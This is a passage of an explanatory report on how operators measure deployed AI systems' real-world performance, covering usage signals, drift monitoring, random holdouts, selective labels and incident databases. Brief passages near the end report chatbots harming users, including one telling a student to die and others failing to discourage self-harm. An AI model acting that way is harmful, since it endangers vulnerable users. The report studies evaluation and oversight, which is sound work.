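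Even verified success can overstate real-world success, because code that passes its tests may never be used, or understate it, because a satisfied user may take working code and leave without comment. In sessions that produced code, managers had slightly higher verified success than software engineers. Anthropic suggests that this may be partly because managers are more inclined to confirm that they got what they asked for.

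Most other products have no tests to pass, so operators look for signs in what users do next. If someone sends a drafted email without edits, the draft may have been good, or the person may not have read it. Heavy editing can mean that the draft was poor or that it was worth improving. An undone suggestion is a stronger sign of failure, but people also undo good work when their plans change. They may also delete bad work weeks later, in a program the operator can't see.

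Repeated requests have a similar weakness. Suppose that 10% of answers fail, and that users ask again after 60% of failed answers and 15% of good ones. Then 19.5% of answers lead to a repeat, and more than two-thirds of those repeats follow a good answer. If a new button makes it easier to request another version, and users start asking again after 20% of good answers, the repeat rate rises to 24% even though the answers are no worse.

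Users sometimes interrupt an AI system even when it is working well. Anthropic found that experienced users of Claude Code interrupted it in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Experienced users also more often let it work without approving each step, in over 40% of sessions compared with roughly 20% for new users. The most likely explanation is that experienced users supervised differently, stepping in when needed instead of approving every action. In 7% of interruptions, users stopped Claude because they had received enough help to continue alone.

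Ratings depend on who gives them and on what those people can judge at the time. A claimant may give the highest rating to a clear, friendly explanation of the appeal rules and discover that it was wrong only when the panel rejects the appeal.

An operator can use follow-up surveys to ask users about later results. The June 2026 Economic Index links survey answers from about 9,700 people to their use of Claude. Of these respondents, 86% reported gains in the speed of their work, 82% in its scope and 69% in its quality. But Anthropic left out anyone with fewer than five sessions in the study period, so people who tried Claude and gave up are largely missing. About 30% of respondents worked in computing and mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of US employees. Anthropic also concedes that people's skills can erode even while they report learning more.

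These signals become more useful if the operator checks them against real outcomes. The operator could contact a random sample of users a month later, or check whether their code is still in use, to estimate how often each signal is wrong. It could then apply the correction for sensitivity and specificity, but only until the product or its users change.

### Whose use is missing

A model's developer sees only part of what people do with the model, and for some uses nobody has a complete record.

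| Type of use | What the model's developer can see | Who may know more |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses whose contracts forbid data retention | Little or nothing after the answer is sent | The business |
| Models on users' own machines | Nothing, unless users share it | The users |
| Personal accounts used at work | The conversation, but often not the employer or what became of the work | The worker |
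| Agents that combine several companies' services | Calls to its own model | Each company, for its own part |

The published results of *Clio* cover only consumers on the free and Pro plans, not business customers or anyone who connects through Anthropic's API. Later studies include some of that traffic, but the study of coding sessions omits work that runs without a person in the conversation, which Anthropic calls a substantial share of activity. That study also had to infer users' occupations from their transcripts, which was possible in only about 70% of sessions. A customer's employees may use software that Anthropic never sees to review every action an agent proposes.

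These gaps are unlikely to be random. A hospital or bank has more reason than a student to insist that nobody keeps its data, and mistakes there may do more harm. Suppose the available records cover 70% of all use and show a problem in 1% of that recorded use. Without assumptions about the other 30%, the overall rate could be anywhere from 0.7% to 30.7%.

### What the EU will require

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act will require high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, to help identify risks and monitor how the systems operate. Providers and the organisations that use the systems will have to keep any logs they control for at least six months, and national authorities will be able to request access. Systems that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for welfare benefits count as high-risk, so the Act would cover the benefits agency's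 assistant. A general chatbot doesn't count as high-risk merely because millions of people use it.

Most of these duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them shortly before then (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They now begin on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as welfare and hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

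Six months is long enough for a 90-day appeal, but not for a debt that comes to light a year later. The Act also doesn't specify exactly which events most high-risk systems must log. But systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data must log the time of each use, the database searched, the inputs that led to a match and the people who verified the result. The list omits inputs that led to no match, so a log could satisfy the Act without the inputs an evaluator would need to find missed matches.

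### Companies reporting on themselves

Developers produced nearly all this evidence themselves, which is an obvious objection to it. They decide which traffic to include, what counts as success and when to publish, and they classify the traffic with their own models. In the study of agents, privacy rules prevented even Anthropic's researchers from inspecting the underlying data by hand. Outsiders can't recalculate the reassuring figures or the alarming ones, such as OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal intent.

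The usual reply is that nobody else holds the data. Outsiders can estimate some kinds of use from public text, and researchers have collected public sets of conversations, but the users in these sets are unusual. When Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on WildChat, a dataset collected by offering free chatbot access, they found that a large share of the requests were for image-generator prompts. Companies also sometimes publish unfavorable results. Anthropic disclosed that its safety classifiers had flagged only 31% of conversations in a cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes, and it listed this cluster among the classifiers' likely misses.

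That reply justifies using the data, but it doesn't make every figure equally credible. A company has more to gain from reporting a high success rate or a low estimate of risky behaviour than from misreporting how many people ask for recipes, and those two figures also have the weakest ground truth. Outside auditors could test these figures without reading private conversations. They could add test conversations with known content to the company's records, choose the questions in advance and compare the results with the known content. The company would still control which real conversations entered the analysis, so the auditors would also need to verify how it drew the sample.

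## How is performance estimated when outcomes arrive late or only for some cases?

When outcomes arrive late, evaluators can estimate a system's accuracy from its inputs, its confidence scores, or an early or substitute result. Each estimate rests on an assumption that evaluators can't fully check until the real outcomes arrive. When outcomes are recorded for only some cases, waiting doesn't help, and the most dependable remedy is to pick some of the unrecorded cases at random and find out the right answer for each.

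### Covariate drift and concept drift

Covariate drift is a change in P(X), the distribution of inputs. If a large employer closes and thousands of its former staff apply to the benefits agency, the rules stay the same, but the assistant receives many claims of a kind it rarely handled before. Concept drift is a change in P(Y|X), the probability of each correct answer for a given input. If the government lowers the savings limit for a benefit from $16,000 to $10,000, a claim from somebody with $12,000 in savings looks the same as it did last year but should now be denied. The overall frequency of each answer can also change. Dolin and colleagues give the example of flu, which becomes more common in some seasons.

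Operators often monitor inputs because these are available immediately. Banks and payment firms commonly use the population stability index, which divides cases into groups and compares each group's share of the total now with its share in an earlier period:

index = sum over groups of (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

If the share of claimants under 40 rises from 50% to 70%, the index is 0.17. If it rises to 75%, the index is 0.27. Firms typically treat anything above 0.2 as a significant shift, according to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026). But the index doesn't measure harm. If the assistant is equally accurate for younger and older claimants, even a large shift in age would not change its overall accuracy.

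After monitoring detects a shift in a model's inputs, analysts still have to estimate its effect. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes a model at Clalit Health Services, an Israeli healthcare provider, that predicts which chronically ill patients are likely to need hospital care so that nurses can contact them first. Clalit trained the model in 2020 on data from 2018 and early 2019. In mid-2023, input monitoring detected a shift in the recorded results of one blood test, lactate dehydrogenase. Analysts then ran the model on data from June 2023 to September 2024, with and without a correction for the shifted values. This comparison measures how much the shift changed the predictions, but it can't show how many patients missed a call they needed from a nurse.

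### Estimating accuracy from the system's own confidence

Many systems attach a probability of being correct to each answer, and evaluators can average these probabilities to estimate accuracy without any new outcomes. If the assistant decides 100 claims, 60 with a confidence of 0.9 and 40 with a confidence of 0.6, the expected number of correct decisions is 60 × 0.9 + 40 × 0.6 = 78, for an estimated accuracy of 78%. Evaluators can estimate particular kinds of error in the same way. If the assistant gives 5,000 denied claimants an average 10% chance of being eligible, the expected number of wrongful denials, based on its own probabilities, is 500.

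This works only if the confidences are calibrated, meaning that, for example, 90% of the decisions made with a confidence of 0.9 are correct. Modern neural networks tend to be overconfident, so developers adjust the confidences using cases with known outcomes. A common method, temperature scaling, divides the network's raw scores by a constant T before converting them into probabilities. With two possible answers and T = 2, a confidence of 0.9 becomes 0.75 and one of 0.6 becomes 0.55. Developers choose the T that makes average confidence equal to measured accuracy.

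An estimate based on calibrated confidence scores can adjust to covariate drift. If only 30 of the next 100 claims have a confidence of 0.9 and the other 70 have 0.6, the estimated number correct falls to 69. That estimate is right as long as the assistant is still correct on 90% of the first group and 60% of the second.

Concept drift breaks this link. Suppose the new savings limit reduces the true accuracy in the first group from 90% to 70%. Of the original 100 decisions, only 60 × 0.7 + 40 × 0.6 = 66 are now correct. The assistant calculates its confidence from the claims, which look the same as before, so the estimate stays at 78. Solozobov notes that such estimates are typically too high under concept drift, so the operator may get no warning that accuracy has fallen.

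Even before any drift, good average calibration can hide large errors in confidence about rare answers. Suppose 95% of the assistant's decisions are approvals, with 97% average confidence and 95% accuracy, and the other 5% are denials, with 60% average confidence and 98% accuracy. Average confidence and accuracy across all decisions are both just over 95%. But if denials rise to 20% of decisions, the accuracy estimated from confidence falls to about 90%, while true accuracy rises to about 96%.

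Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, deal with this by calibrating each answer separately. Their tool, MOVAL, combines several measures of confidence and can estimate sensitivity and other measures besides accuracy. In tests on six tasks with natural and medical images, they report that it reduced the error of the estimates by 43% for real-world classification and by more than half for outlining structures in images. They focused mainly on shifts in how the images were acquired, such as a different scanning protocol at another hospital, so their results are little evidence of what would happen if doctors changed their definition of the disease.

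### What input monitoring missed in an experiment

Solozobov tested these kinds of monitoring on a public dataset of 590,540 online transactions, 3.5% of them fraudulent. He trained a simple fraud model on the first 30 days and monitored it over five later 30-day windows. The monitors tracked 52 input features, the model's scores and its uncertainty. He combined their readings with the age and completeness of the confirmed outcomes to produce one score. This score measured how well the available evidence supported decisions about the model.

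He then altered the data himself, so he knew what the monitors should detect. For covariate drift, he added increasing amounts of random noise to three features. For mixed drift, he added noise and switched the fraud label on 3% to 30% of transactions. In the last scenario, he left the inputs alone and relabelled more and more frauds as legitimate, until the recorded fraud rate fell to 0.2%.

| Change to the data | Windows in which the monitors reacted | Model's F1 score in the last window |
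|---|---|---|
| None | (comparison) | 0.142 |
| Covariate drift | 5 of 5 | 0.123 |
| Mixed drift | 5 of 5 | 0.041 |
| Changed labels, same inputs | 0 of 5 | 0.008 |

The F1 score combines the share of frauds that the model catches with the share of its fraud alerts that are correct, and a perfect model scores 1. The monitors did not react to the largest loss of performance. They did react in the first window of covariate drift, although the F1 score was 0.179, practically the same as the 0.178 without drift. They caught the mixed drift only because the inputs had changed too.

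Even a better algorithm couldn't detect changed labels from the inputs and the system's outputs alone. Suppose the agency receives identical claims in two months, but the savings limit changes between them. The assistant gives the same answers with the same confidence in both months, so any monitor that uses only the claims, answers and confidences must produce the same readings. If it raises a false alarm in 1% of months under the old limit, it will also raise an alarm in only 1% of months under the new one, when the answers are wrong. To do better, evaluators need other information, such as some correct answers or the news that the law has changed, or they need to assume that a harmful change will also show up in the inputs.

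The perfect detection rates deserve less weight. Solozobov's study is a single-author preprint that uses injected drift, and its fraud model was weak even before the drift, with an F1 score of 0.133. A monitor was counted as reacting if the combined score fell more than 0.05 below its value for the same window without the injected drift. A real operator has no drift-free version of the same month for comparison. In the last scenario, relabelling frauds also changed how common fraud was, so the scenario didn't test concept drift alone. Solozobov built only three of the seven types of monitor he proposes. The missing ones include complaint rates and early outcomes, which can contain information about the correct answers.

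He also simulated blind periods of 30 to 180 days. Without drift, the evidence score fell below his minimum of 0.5 after about 32 days. By day 60 it was 0.42 without drift and 0.24 with concept drift. These results follow from decay formulas built into the simulator, including one for how fast old outcomes lose their value, so they aren't measurements of how quickly evidence goes stale. His practical advice, which doesn't depend on them, is to check real outcomes at intervals shorter than the longest gap in evidence the operator can tolerate. If the agency can accept at most one month of undetected mistakes, a 90-day appeal is too slow and the agency has to review some claims itself.

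### Separating harmful changes from harmless ones

Input monitors also raise alarms about shifts that do no damage. Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, try to avoid this by training a second model to predict the first model's errors. They use cases with known outcomes to choose a cut-off for the predicted error, above which most cases do have large errors. Once the system is in use, they track the share of cases above the cut-off and raise an alarm when it clearly exceeds the original rate of large errors plus a chosen tolerance. The calculation uses confidence sequences, so the operator can check the result after every case.

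The second model only needs to rank cases roughly by the size of their errors, not predict each error accurately. In tests on four datasets, including house prices and bicycle rentals, it explained less than 30% of the variation in errors, but the cut-off still caught between 40% and 90% of the high-error cases. False flags almost always made up less than 25% of all flags, though they reached 40% in some runs. Amoukou and colleagues had created the weak spots on purpose, by removing most of the training data for certain groups and reintroducing those groups later, which favours a method designed to find groups the model handles badly.

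The method limits false alarms if cases with small errors don't cross the cut-off more often than before, but it can't guarantee that harmful changes trigger an alarm. After the change in the savings limit, the second model would flag the same claims as before, so no alarm would sound. The test also averages over the whole period since monitoring began, so it becomes slower to detect changes as time passes. If 10% of cases were above the cut-off for 100 days and the share then doubled to 20%, the running average would take 25 days to reach 12%.

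The inputs may also shift because of a change in the records rather than in the people they describe. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music-streaming service that predicts which subscribers will cancel. If recorded listening falls, subscribers may be losing interest, or the software that combines the data tables may have failed and filled in zeros for people who still listen every day.

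The two explanations call for different estimates. Importance weighting takes old cases with known outcomes and gives more weight to those that resemble current ones. If inactive subscribers have grown from 20% to 50% of the total, each old inactive case gets a weight of 2.5 and each old active case gets 0.625. If accuracy is 95% for active subscribers and 70% for inactive ones, the overall estimate drops from 90% to 82.5%. This is reasonable if people really are listening less, but wrong if the zeros are a recording fault, because the affected subscribers still behave like active ones. Optimal transport instead assumes that only the recording has changed, so it matches each new record with an old one and keeps the old outcome.

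Leest and colleagues simulated both problems and measured how far each method's estimate was from the model's actual F1 score. The table gives the average error over 30 draws.

| What changed | Assuming no change in performance | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscribers' behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Failed combination of tables | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

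When both changed, assuming that performance had stayed the same gave the best of the three estimates. The paper's proposed remedy is to record faults in the data pipeline, reproduce them on old cases with known outcomes, and also adjust for changes in the population. This generally improved the estimates in experiments with simulated faults. But operators can reproduce only the faults they have noticed, and the method still assumes that the underlying relation between people's behaviour and their decision to cancel is stable.

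*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) introduces another new estimator, which combines the system's predictions with those of a foundation model, a general-purpose model trained on a broad range of data. The estimate depends on how closely the system's predictions agree with the combined predictions. The paper reports substantial improvements over earlier methods when the data have shifted. However, agreement is weak evidence if both models make the same mistake. For example, a foundation model trained before the savings limit changed could agree with every outdated decision the assistant makes.

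### Early outcomes and stand-in labels

Outcomes rarely all arrive at once, so evaluators can use the early ones to estimate the final total. Suppose 20% of successful appeals usually finish within 60 days. If evaluators count 40 successful appeals of January's denials after 60 days, they can project a final total of 40/0.2 = 200. Unlike an estimate based on the model's confidence, this one uses real outcomes, so it can respond to concept drift. However, it assumes that the timing stays stable and that early cases resemble later ones. If the appeals panel hires more staff and finishes 40% of the successful appeals within 60 days, evaluators will count 80 and wrongly project 400.

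Evaluators can also replace the missing outcome with another record that should usually agree with it. Dolin and colleagues list billing codes, laboratory results, and 30-day hospital readmission, which can substitute for 90-day readmission. They warn that these substitutes contain errors and can become less reliable over time. For example, if a hospital changes how it bills for a disease, its AI system may suddenly appear to get worse.

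In radiology, the usual stand-in for the outcome is the report a doctor writes about each scan. Checking AI results against thousands of reports by hand takes too long, and older text-processing software didn't handle differences in doctors' writing well. *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (2025) examines whether a group of openly available language models can extract the diagnoses more consistently than a single one, since individual models vary. The benefit depends on how much their mistakes overlap. If three models each misread 5% of reports, a majority vote will be wrong about 0.7% of the time if their errors are independent, but 5% of the time if they all misread the same reports.

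Even a perfectly extracted diagnosis can be a poor check on the AI if the radiologist saw the AI's result first. Suppose 100 scans show bleeding in the brain and the AI finds 80 of them. Radiologists who read the scans without seeing the AI's result find 18 of the 20 it missed, so the AI appears to have caught 80 of 98, or 82%. If the AI's all-clear makes them less careful and they find only 12, its apparent sensitivity rises to 80 of 92, or 87%, because they missed more of its errors. Independent second readings of a random sample would reveal this bias, and evaluators could use them to correct the estimate with prediction-powered inference.

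Practice lags behind these methods. In the interviews for *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, comparing AI results with reports by hand was fairly common, but ten participants were not monitoring at all, because many of their projects were still at an early stage. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, has put 17 of its own imaging algorithms into use since 2019 but has only recently increased its focus on monitoring them. It also states that few reports of practical experience exist.

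Dolin and colleagues cite a figure of 9% for AI tools with a surveillance plan. It comes from an October 2024 review by Muralidharan and colleagues of gaps in what manufacturers report about devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration, so some firms may have plans they didn't report. A newer count, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, is even less encouraging, but it relies on public registries up to 5 December 2025 and may miss manufacturers' internal studies. Testing is also limited in research on monitoring. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* reviews 44 studies and concludes that many propose designs or prototypes, while fewer test them in realistic use.

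### When the decision hides the outcome

Ordinary accuracy figures are misleading when outcomes exist only for cases decided a particular way, a problem known as selective labels. For example, a lender may find that only 5% of its approved borrowers default, but it can't tell from that figure how many rejected applicants would have repaid.

The agency can estimate how many denials were wrong by reopening a random sample. Suppose it suspects that a new version of the assistant is far too strict. It chooses 50 of the month's 5,000 denials at random and has experienced caseworkers decide them again without seeing the assistant's decision. If they find that 30 of the 50 were wrong, the estimated error rate is 60%, or 3,000 wrongful denials. The usual margin of error is about 14 percentage points, so the plausible range is roughly 2,300 to 3,700. That range is wide, but even its low end would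 justify withdrawing the new version. The agency would need a larger sample to confirm that wrongful denials are rare, because even if all 50 sampled denials were correct, up to about 290 of the 5,000 could plausibly be wrong.

Caseworkers can establish eligibility later, but a lender can't find out whether rejected applicants would repay without lending to some of them. It can do this with a random holdout, a small, randomly chosen group of cases in which the operator doesn't act on the system's decision. Suppose a lender approves 200 of 10,000 rejected applicants at random, and 40 of them default. It estimates that about 20% of all the rejected applicants would have defaulted, give or take 6 points. If each default costs $5,000 and each repaid loan earns $600, the test costs $200,000 − $96,000 = $104,000. The lender can then work out whether its approval threshold makes sense, which it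 could not do from its approved loans alone.

### Weighting by the probability of selection

A holdout doesn't have to give every case the same chance. Suppose the assistant regards 1,000 of the 5,000 denials as borderline and 4,000 as clear. The agency reviews 10% of the borderline cases and 2.5% of the clear ones, 100 from each group, and finds 70 and 20 mistakes. The raw error rate in the sample is 45%. Inverse-probability weighting, the general form of the earlier correction for city and rural files, divides each mistake by its case's chance of selection:

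estimated total = sum over mistakes found of 1 / (probability of selecting that case)

Each mistake found in a borderline case represents 10 mistakes, and each one found in a clear case represents 40. The estimate is therefore 70 × 10 + 20 × 40 = 1,500 wrongful denials, or 30%, with a range of about 1,200 to 1,800. Dolin and colleagues suggest that evaluators spend their limited effort on the cases about which a model is least certain. This is a sensible way to find mistakes, and weighting the same sample also gives an overall rate that doesn't overcount those cases.

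Weighting can't represent cases that had no chance of selection, such as those in the offices with closed records. It is also unreliable when the chance was very small. If a reviewed case had a 1-in-1,000 chance of selection, a mistake in it adds 1,000 to the estimated number of mistakes, so a single clerical error could decide the result.

Evaluators sometimes apply the same formula when the cases weren't chosen at random, for example when caseworkers reopened files that worried them. They then have to estimate each file's chance of selection from the agency's records. The result is correct only if those records include everything that affected both the selection and the likelihood of a mistake. If a caseworker reopened a file because the claimant sounded desperate on the phone, and nobody recorded this, the weights will be wrong.

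### Comparing lenient and strict deciders

Where a holdout isn't possible, differences between human deciders can reveal some of the missing outcomes. Suppose the agency assigns claims to caseworkers at random and later audits every payment. Two caseworkers each handle 1,000 claims. The lenient one approves 900, of which 81 turn out to be ineligible, and the strict one approves 700, of which 21 are ineligible. Because random assignment makes the two sets of claims comparable, the lenient caseworker's 200 additional approvals account for 60 more ineligible claims and 140 more eligible ones. About 70% of the claims that only the strict caseworker would have denied were therefore eligible.

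This calculation assumes that the lenient caseworker would approve everything the strict one approves. If the two disagree about which claims are good, not just about how cautious to be, the 200 additional approvals don't correspond to any real group of claims.

Evaluators can use the same records to test the AI assistant. They take the lenient caseworker's 900 approvals, whose eligibility the audit has established, and have the assistant reject the 200 it rates least likely to be eligible. If 15 of the remaining 700 are ineligible, the assistant has done better than the strict caseworker, who approved 21 ineligible claims among the same number of approvals. But the test can't cover the 100 claims that even the lenient caseworker denied. The assistant might have approved some of them in real use, and nobody knows whether it would have been right.

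### Bounds without assumptions

Evaluators who don't want to rely on such assumptions can calculate the best and worst possible cases. In the earlier example, 650 of the 5,000 denied claimants appealed, and 200 won. The other 4,350 might all have been rightly denied or all wrongly denied, so the number of wrongful denials lies between 200 and 4,550, or between 4% and 91% of the total. This range is too wide to help much with a decision, but it shows how much any narrower estimate depends on assumptions about the people who didn't appeal.

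Bounds are more useful when only a few outcomes are missing. Suppose the agency draws its 50 random denials but can't reach ten of the claimants. Of the other 40 decisions, 24 were wrong. Ignoring the missing ten gives an error rate of 60%, which assumes they resemble the rest. If all ten were right, the sample's error rate would be 24/50, or 48%, and if all ten were wrong, it would be 34/50, or 68%. Adding the margin of error at each end widens the range to between 34% and 81%. Even the lowest figure means about 1,700 wrongful denials a month, so the agency can act without knowing how many of the missing ten were wrong.

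### Why operators hesitate to use holdouts

For *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025), Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues held seven focus groups with 37 practitioners from six organisations in banking, financial technology, industrial technology and e-commerce. Participants in three groups described systems whose actions hid the outcomes needed to judge them. Two groups reported using holdouts. One of these teams makes predictions for a portion of its traffic without acting on them. Another team asks customers whether its intervention was appropriate.

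In two other groups, regulation and business risk prevented teams from withholding the intervention. One participant explained that missed cases were costly, while false alarms seemed less serious. The business therefore has a reason to intervene whenever in doubt, so it rarely learns how many interventions were unnecessary. Elsewhere, experiments were expensive, their effects were small, and teams with little monitoring preferred to spend their time developing models. Six of the seven groups tracked their models' predictions, but only four tracked outcomes.

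Seven sessions with volunteers, recruited partly through LinkedIn and the researchers' own contacts, can't establish how common holdouts are, but they suggest that the difficulty is often organisational. A team can know exactly which outcomes it is missing and still lack permission to collect them.

Holdouts also raise a serious ethical objection, because they can leave people without help that the operator believes they need. If Clalit withheld nurses' calls from some high-risk patients to test its predictions, a patient might end up in hospital as a result. A lender that approves applicants at random may leave some of them with debts they can't repay.

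The usual defense of holdouts is that going without one also harms people, though nobody counts them. This is convincing when the operator doesn't know whether its intervention helps, or can't offer it to everyone. If nurses have time to call only 200 of 300 patients with similar risk scores, choosing the 200 by lottery is at least as fair as choosing them by tiny differences in score, and the other 100 form a holdout without reducing the number of patients called. The defense is much weaker when a treatment is known to work and there is enough for everyone. Evaluators should then accept wider bounds on their estimates, or compare the patients of lenient and strict doctors, rather than withhold the treatment.

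The objection hardly applies to the agency, because reopening a denial takes nothing away from the claimant. The review measures the assistant's mistakes. Measuring its effect would require a comparison, such as a randomised trial, but the agency can correct the 30 wrongful denials it has found without waiting for one. It also has good reason to reopen the other 4,950 denials, of which about 2,970 are probably wrong.

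## What do incident reports reveal about unreported harm?

Incident reports can show that a harm is possible and how it came about, but the number of reports is a poor guide to how much harm goes unreported. The number depends on three things:

reports = exposure × harm per exposure × probability that someone reports a harm

Suppose AI assistants across a country decide 1 million benefits claims a year, 1 decision in 1,000 does serious harm, and the press reports 1% of these harms. That gives 1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 10 reports. The next year the assistants decide 2 million claims, and growing public interest raises the share of harms reported to 1.5%. The number of reports triples to 30, although each decision is as risky as before.

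Dividing by exposure solves only part of the problem, because the chance that a harm is reported can also change. Reports per million claims still rise from 10 to 15, which looks like a 50% increase in risk. But the same 30 reports could come from assistants that had become twice as safe, if the chance of a harm being reported had risen to 3%. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) therefore estimates exposure and harm separately before comparing two periods.

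Published incident counts rarely show how often AI systems cause harm. TIME reported that incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public archive, rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, partly because media coverage increased. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation with its own incident monitor, also compares incidents with the total volume of AI news. Its website describes this share as falling, while its 2026 talk at the AAAI conference described it as stable. Neither figure measures harm per use. The share would fall if newspapers printed more stories about AI companies' stock prices, even if harm stayed the same.

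It isn't clear whether incidents are becoming more likely to be reported. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that individual incidents may attract less coverage as AI becomes routine. If so, the number of reports could level off while harm grows.

### How cases get into the databases

Outside contributors supply the AI Incident Database, mostly with news articles they happen to come across. Mengesha and colleagues counted 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named people. Editors then decide what qualifies. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells them to look for a specific event, a harm or near harm, and an AI system without which the harm probably wouldn't have happened in the same way. It counts as a near harm if a worker cuts the power to a robot that is moving dangerously, but usually not if the robot detects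 the fault and shuts itself down. The editors record allegations without ruling on whether they are true.

The OECD's monitor is largely automatic. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort about 1,000 AI-related events a day into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to harm) and unrelated news. The page gives the daily number of incidents and hazards as about 10 in one place and about 30 in another. The system adds articles to an event for only four days, so a lawsuit or investigation months later is likely to appear as a new event. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for US cases of chatbots and self-harm in 2025 and found 77 matching entries, which came down to three individual cases after they removed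 duplicates and general articles.

Human editors introduce different distortions. The AI Incident Database (2026) added 109 incidents between February and April 2026, including older ones that an editor found by searching the Balkan press. A later roundup from the database contains a cluster of cases from Kosovo because an editor noticed reports of manipulated media around an election there and then searched earlier local coverage. The editor warns against using such clusters to measure how often harm occurs, and suggests that a low count for another small country may only mean that nobody has searched its newspapers.

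### Harms that never become incidents

Mengesha and colleagues describe a series of six filters that a harm must pass through to enter a database. Somebody has to notice the harm, recognise that AI played a part and record it. The record has to reach a person who reports it, the database has to pick up the report, and the case has to fit the database's definition.

Differences at each filter compound. Suppose a dramatic harm has a 90% chance of passing each of six filters and a quiet harm has a 50% chance. About 53% of the dramatic harms would enter the database, but only 1.6% of the quiet ones. Fifty entries of each kind would then represent about 94 dramatic harms and 3,200 quiet ones.

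Much of this difference comes from what journalists consider newsworthy. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that journalists favour surprising or controversial events, and that only a very small fraction of the incidents they cover reach the AI Incident Database, almost always through English-language articles. A shocking answer from an American chatbot is easy to capture, particularly if it spreads on social media. Mengesha and colleagues contrast this with a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. No applicant can afford to pursue the matter, no journalist covers it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone identifying the pattern.

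*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) points out that databases define an incident as a single event, which excludes damage that builds up over months or years. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) explains that two years after the AI Incident Database opened, its editors had a backlog of "issues" that didn't fit the definition of an incident. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, probably undercounts growing dependence on chatbots and subtle persuasion for the same reason. It also contains no accounts from the children themselves, because every case came through a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform.

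Other harms stay private. When a chatbot fails to discourage someone from self-harm, the conversation seldom enters a database unless physical injury follows. Sometimes the victims can't know they were harmed. A claimant who receives a refusal has no way to tell that the assistant misread her savings, and a job applicant may never learn that software ranked him 300th.

### What companies disclose

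Even a biased collection of incident reports can reveal harms that developers overlook. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compared 869 incidents with the risks that developers listed in model cards, the documents they publish alongside their models. The largest share of incidents involved malicious use and misinformation, which developers seldom mentioned. News coverage may exaggerate that share, but these harms did occur.

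A larger comparison, *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, November 2026), merged three databases into a set of 9,001 incidents since 2016. It compared these with filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), in which listed companies must describe risks that matter to investors. For 1,901 incidents, at least one company involved had filed both before and after the incident. In half of these cases, no company involved had disclosed that type of risk before the incident or in its next filing.

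The filings covered the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as false answers and security flaws, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. In November 2024, for example, a chatbot from Alphabet, Google's parent company, told a student to die, and changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish media by 60–80%. Alphabet's filings covered the type of risk behind the first incident but not the second. The filings exist to protect investors, so companies have no reason to include harms that cost them nothing.

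Every incident in the study was already public, so the figure of one half doesn't measure hidden harm. It shows how little an outsider would have learned from the companies alone, especially as they themselves reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents. The share of incidents without a matching disclosure fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But a vague warning about the right type of risk counted as a match, and only 23 incidents led a company to add details of the product, technology or harm involved. The study also excludes private companies such as OpenAI, which was linked to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet.

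### Mandatory reports on medical devices

Some harm goes unreported even where the law requires reporting. Manufacturers of medical devices must tell the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if they happened again. Doctors and patients may report but don't have to, as *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* explains. The reports go into a public database called MAUDE.

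Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, linked 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 to 823 AI devices. The reports cover 857 malfunctions, 84 injuries and 2 deaths. A laboratory system that identifies microbes accounts for 319 reports and a home blood glucose monitor for 275, together 63% of the total. The paper's text attributes more than 98% of reports to fewer than five devices, but its own table puts the four largest product categories at only 82%. Babic and colleagues caution that the two products with the most reports may not be worse than others, because their makers may report more diligently. Nobody can calculate a failure rate without knowing how often people used each device.

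The reports also lack basic facts. None of the 943 gives the location of the event, 32% lack its date (compared with about 22% for medical devices in general), and 30% lack the reporter's occupation (compared with about 13%). The categories can also mislead. Both reports classed as deaths involved users of the glucose monitor, but neither gave any sign that the device was to blame.

Each form covers only a single event, which is a more fundamental weakness. Babic and colleagues imagine a device that estimates an 80% chance of disease for each of 100 patients, when only 30 of them have it. The device is badly calibrated, but no single prediction is demonstrably wrong, so nobody has a malfunction to report. Drift doesn't count as a reportable event either. The system therefore provides no way to report some of the faults that evaluators most need to find.

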